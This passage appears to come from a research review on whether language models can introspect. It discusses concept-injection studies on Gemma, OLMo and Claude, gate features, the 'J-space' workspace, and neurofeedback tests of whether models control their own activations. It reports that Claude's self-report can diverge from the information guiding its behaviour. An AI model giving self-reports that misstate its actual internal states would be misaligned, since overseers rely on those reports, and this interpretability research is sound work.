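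In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald went further and argued that Qwen had direct access to its own state at some layers, because it reported injections much more often when asked about itself than when asked about another model. They then noticed that the prompt about another model was also much longer. Qwen also reported injections less often when given long prompts about itself, so they lost confidence in the argument.

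### How Gemma gets from no to yes

Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. In their tests with 500 concepts, the model detected about 39% of injections at the layer and strength they chose, with no false alarms.

They divided the network's activity into many thousands of *features*, patterns that they could measure and change separately. Some features, which they call gates, make the model more likely to answer "No" and are most active when nobody has injected anything. Others, which they call evidence carriers, suppress the gates and become more active as the injection gets stronger. If they suppress the gates enough, the model answers "Yes".

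To test this, the researchers injected a concept but returned the gates to their usual level. The rate of noticing fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also set the gates to the levels they would have during an injection, without injecting anything, and the model then reported an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. This is good evidence that the gates help cause the answer.

The gates mattered much less for naming the concept. The researchers tested naming separately by prefilling the reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so that the model only had to name the concept. Returning the gates to normal lowered the success rate from 57.7% to 46.2%. So noticing and naming depend on largely different parts of the network, as Lederman and Mahowald's results suggested.

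However, content does affect the first stage. Some evidence carriers respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the concept is granite, while others respond to things like interjections. Hundreds of thousands of these carriers act on a much smaller set of gates. A thought's subject can therefore affect whether the model detects it, even though the gates carry little information about that subject.

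Nobody had trained Gemma to detect injections. Its *base* version, which has had only the first stage of training, reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. To find out when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested versions of another model, OLMo, saved at different points in its training. The ability appeared when OLMo was trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and pairs on any subject they tried were enough. Training on good answers alone didn't produce it.

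Later training also hides the ability. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations responsible for refusals, the share of injections the model noticed at a weaker strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

This mechanism isn't much like the one Nichols and Stich propose, which copies the content of a belief into a report of it. Many of Gemma's gates are active around negative answers in general, so they don't seem to exist to monitor the model's own states. They work more like a smoke alarm, which responds to burning toast and burning curtains alike without representing either. Macar and colleagues show that the detection is more complicated than a single push towards "yes", but Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its states *as* its own, and this result doesn't provide it.

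### The part of a model that it can report

Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic studied how a model reports *what* is going on inside it. They started from a neuroscience theory that the brain does most of its work in separate unconscious processes and makes a small part of the results available to all of them in a "global workspace". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of someone reading, who can describe a plan to go shopping but not how his brain is adjusting his posture.

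In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) took each word a model can produce and looked for the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to say it, either immediately or later. They calculated how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. Averaging picks out what the model is generally ready to say rather than what it is about to say in a particular text. They call the part of the activations built from a few of these patterns the *J-space*.

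In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was present just before it answered "Soccer". When they swapped that pattern for the one for "rugby" and changed nothing else, it answered "Rugby".

They also ran a version of Lindsey's test in which they prefilled the model's claim to have detected a thought, so the test measured only whether the model could name the thought. With nothing injected, the model's most common answer was "elephant", and the pattern for "elephant" was already there while the model was reading the question. The model was wrong that someone had injected the thought, but it may have been right about what was in its activations, so this may not be the same kind of confabulation as Qwen's "apple", though it looks similar. When the researchers injected the pattern for another word, such as "lightning", while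 the model read the question, the model named that word in most trials, and the word didn't appear anywhere else in its answer.

To test whether the J-space was responsible, they took concept patterns made by Lindsey's method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance. But when they used it alone to swap the thing the model was thinking of, the new answer became one of the model's five most likely words on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the rest. This may help explain why models so rarely name injected concepts, since most of what Lindsey injected was in a form the models can't easily report.

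What a model can report may also differ from what guides its behaviour, as Nisbett and Wilson found with people. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. They found the same result across eight passages. The model was still using the right information to write, while its report relied on a separate representation that was now wrong.

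Still, these results make it harder to extend Gopnik's account to models. Claude's answer about the sport came from the representation itself, with no sign that it had inferred the sport from evidence. Claude also uses the same patterns in reasoning. When it had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, replacing the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern changed its answer from 8 to 6. Reports that draw on the same representations as reasoning look more like the copying that Nichols and Stich describe than like applying a theory.

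But naming a sport doesn't require any idea of what thinking is. Like the three-year-old who says "pencils", Claude may have produced "Soccer" without representing soccer as something it was thinking of. In one example, though, the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, and the J-space contained "thinking" and "imagine" as well as "orange". Those words might represent what Claude was doing, or they might only reflect the instruction.

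In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the discovery a "reportable subframe" of the model's activity. Their commentary is useful as an outside view, although they exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey while Anthropic was revising its report. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

### Changing a state on purpose

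A model might also show some knowledge of its states by controlling them. Lindsey told models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The pattern for that word in their activations became stronger. When he told them *not* to think about the word, the pattern was weaker than when he told them to, but often still above its usual level. People told not to think of a white bear similarly tend to think of one. But Lindsey's instructions name the word, so a model could follow them without knowing anything about its own state.

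Koshiro Aoki and colleagues designed a harder test in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. They borrowed it from experiments in which a person watches a circle that grows whenever her brain activity gets closer to a target pattern. Nobody tells her what the pattern is, but she can learn to make the circle grow.

In the version for models, the model had to output the same sentence 50 times and received a score after each attempt. The researchers based the score on how positive, morally acceptable or true the sentence seemed from the model's activations, but told the model only to get the highest score it could. They rewarded more of that quality in some sessions, less of it in others, and gave random scores in the rest.

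They say that a model has *strict privileged access* to a quantity if an outside observer who knows only its input and output texts can't reliably work it out, but the model can, because its internal states encode it. This is stricter than many earlier experiments required, but it is weaker than the privileged access that Ryle denied, because it limits what the observer may look at. Aoki and his colleagues could read the quantity from the activations, which is how they calculated the score.

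They tested four open models and compared the two directions of reward in 120 settings. In 45, the difference was statistically significant in the expected direction after correcting for the number of tests, so chance is unlikely to explain most of these results. But the effects were small and inconsistent. Of the 45, 19 came from Qwen3-8B and only 6 from the larger Qwen3-32B.

More than half of the significant results (24) came from the sessions about positive and negative sentences, which may have a simple explanation. The activations became more positive over time whatever the reward, so scores would have risen for a model rewarded for positivity and fallen for one rewarded for negativity. Rising scores are good news, and a conversation full of good news might make the activations more positive without the model controlling them.

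Aoki and colleagues conclude that models didn't show reliable control, but add that failing this test doesn't prove they lack the ability. Failing it is also weak evidence about whether they can *report* their states. A person may know she is anxious and be unable to do anything about it.

### From concepts to beliefs

An injected concept has content, but it isn't obviously a belief, a desire or any other intentional state. Someone thinking about bread may believe there is bread in the cupboard, want some, or just have the word in her head. A model that correctly reports an injected thought about bread hasn't shown that it can tell these apart, and Gopnik's argument is about states like beliefs and desires.

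Concept injection is also very unnatural, as Lindsey acknowledges. Models never undergo it in ordinary use, and they may notice it only because it puts them in such an odd state. If so, the ability would give them almost no information about their ordinary states. But models might also be better at reporting states that arise normally than patterns researchers force on them. The experiments can't settle this, because researchers can't be certain what a model should report unless they intervene.

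Researchers have run these tests on only a few models, and the results depend heavily on the layer, the strength of the injection and the wording of the prompt. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat Lindsey's experiments on Claude because they can't access its activations. They have to use open models, which may work differently.

A more relevant experiment would change something a model takes to be true, such as whether a bridge is open. Researchers could confirm the change from the routes the model recommends, then ask what it believes about the bridge and what it believed before. To test self-knowledge and not just knowledge of bridges, they would also have to ask whether it believes the bridge is open or is only supposing so for the sake of the question. The closest work on goals is probably the Plunkett group's research on trained preferences, but those preferences belonged to invented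 characters.
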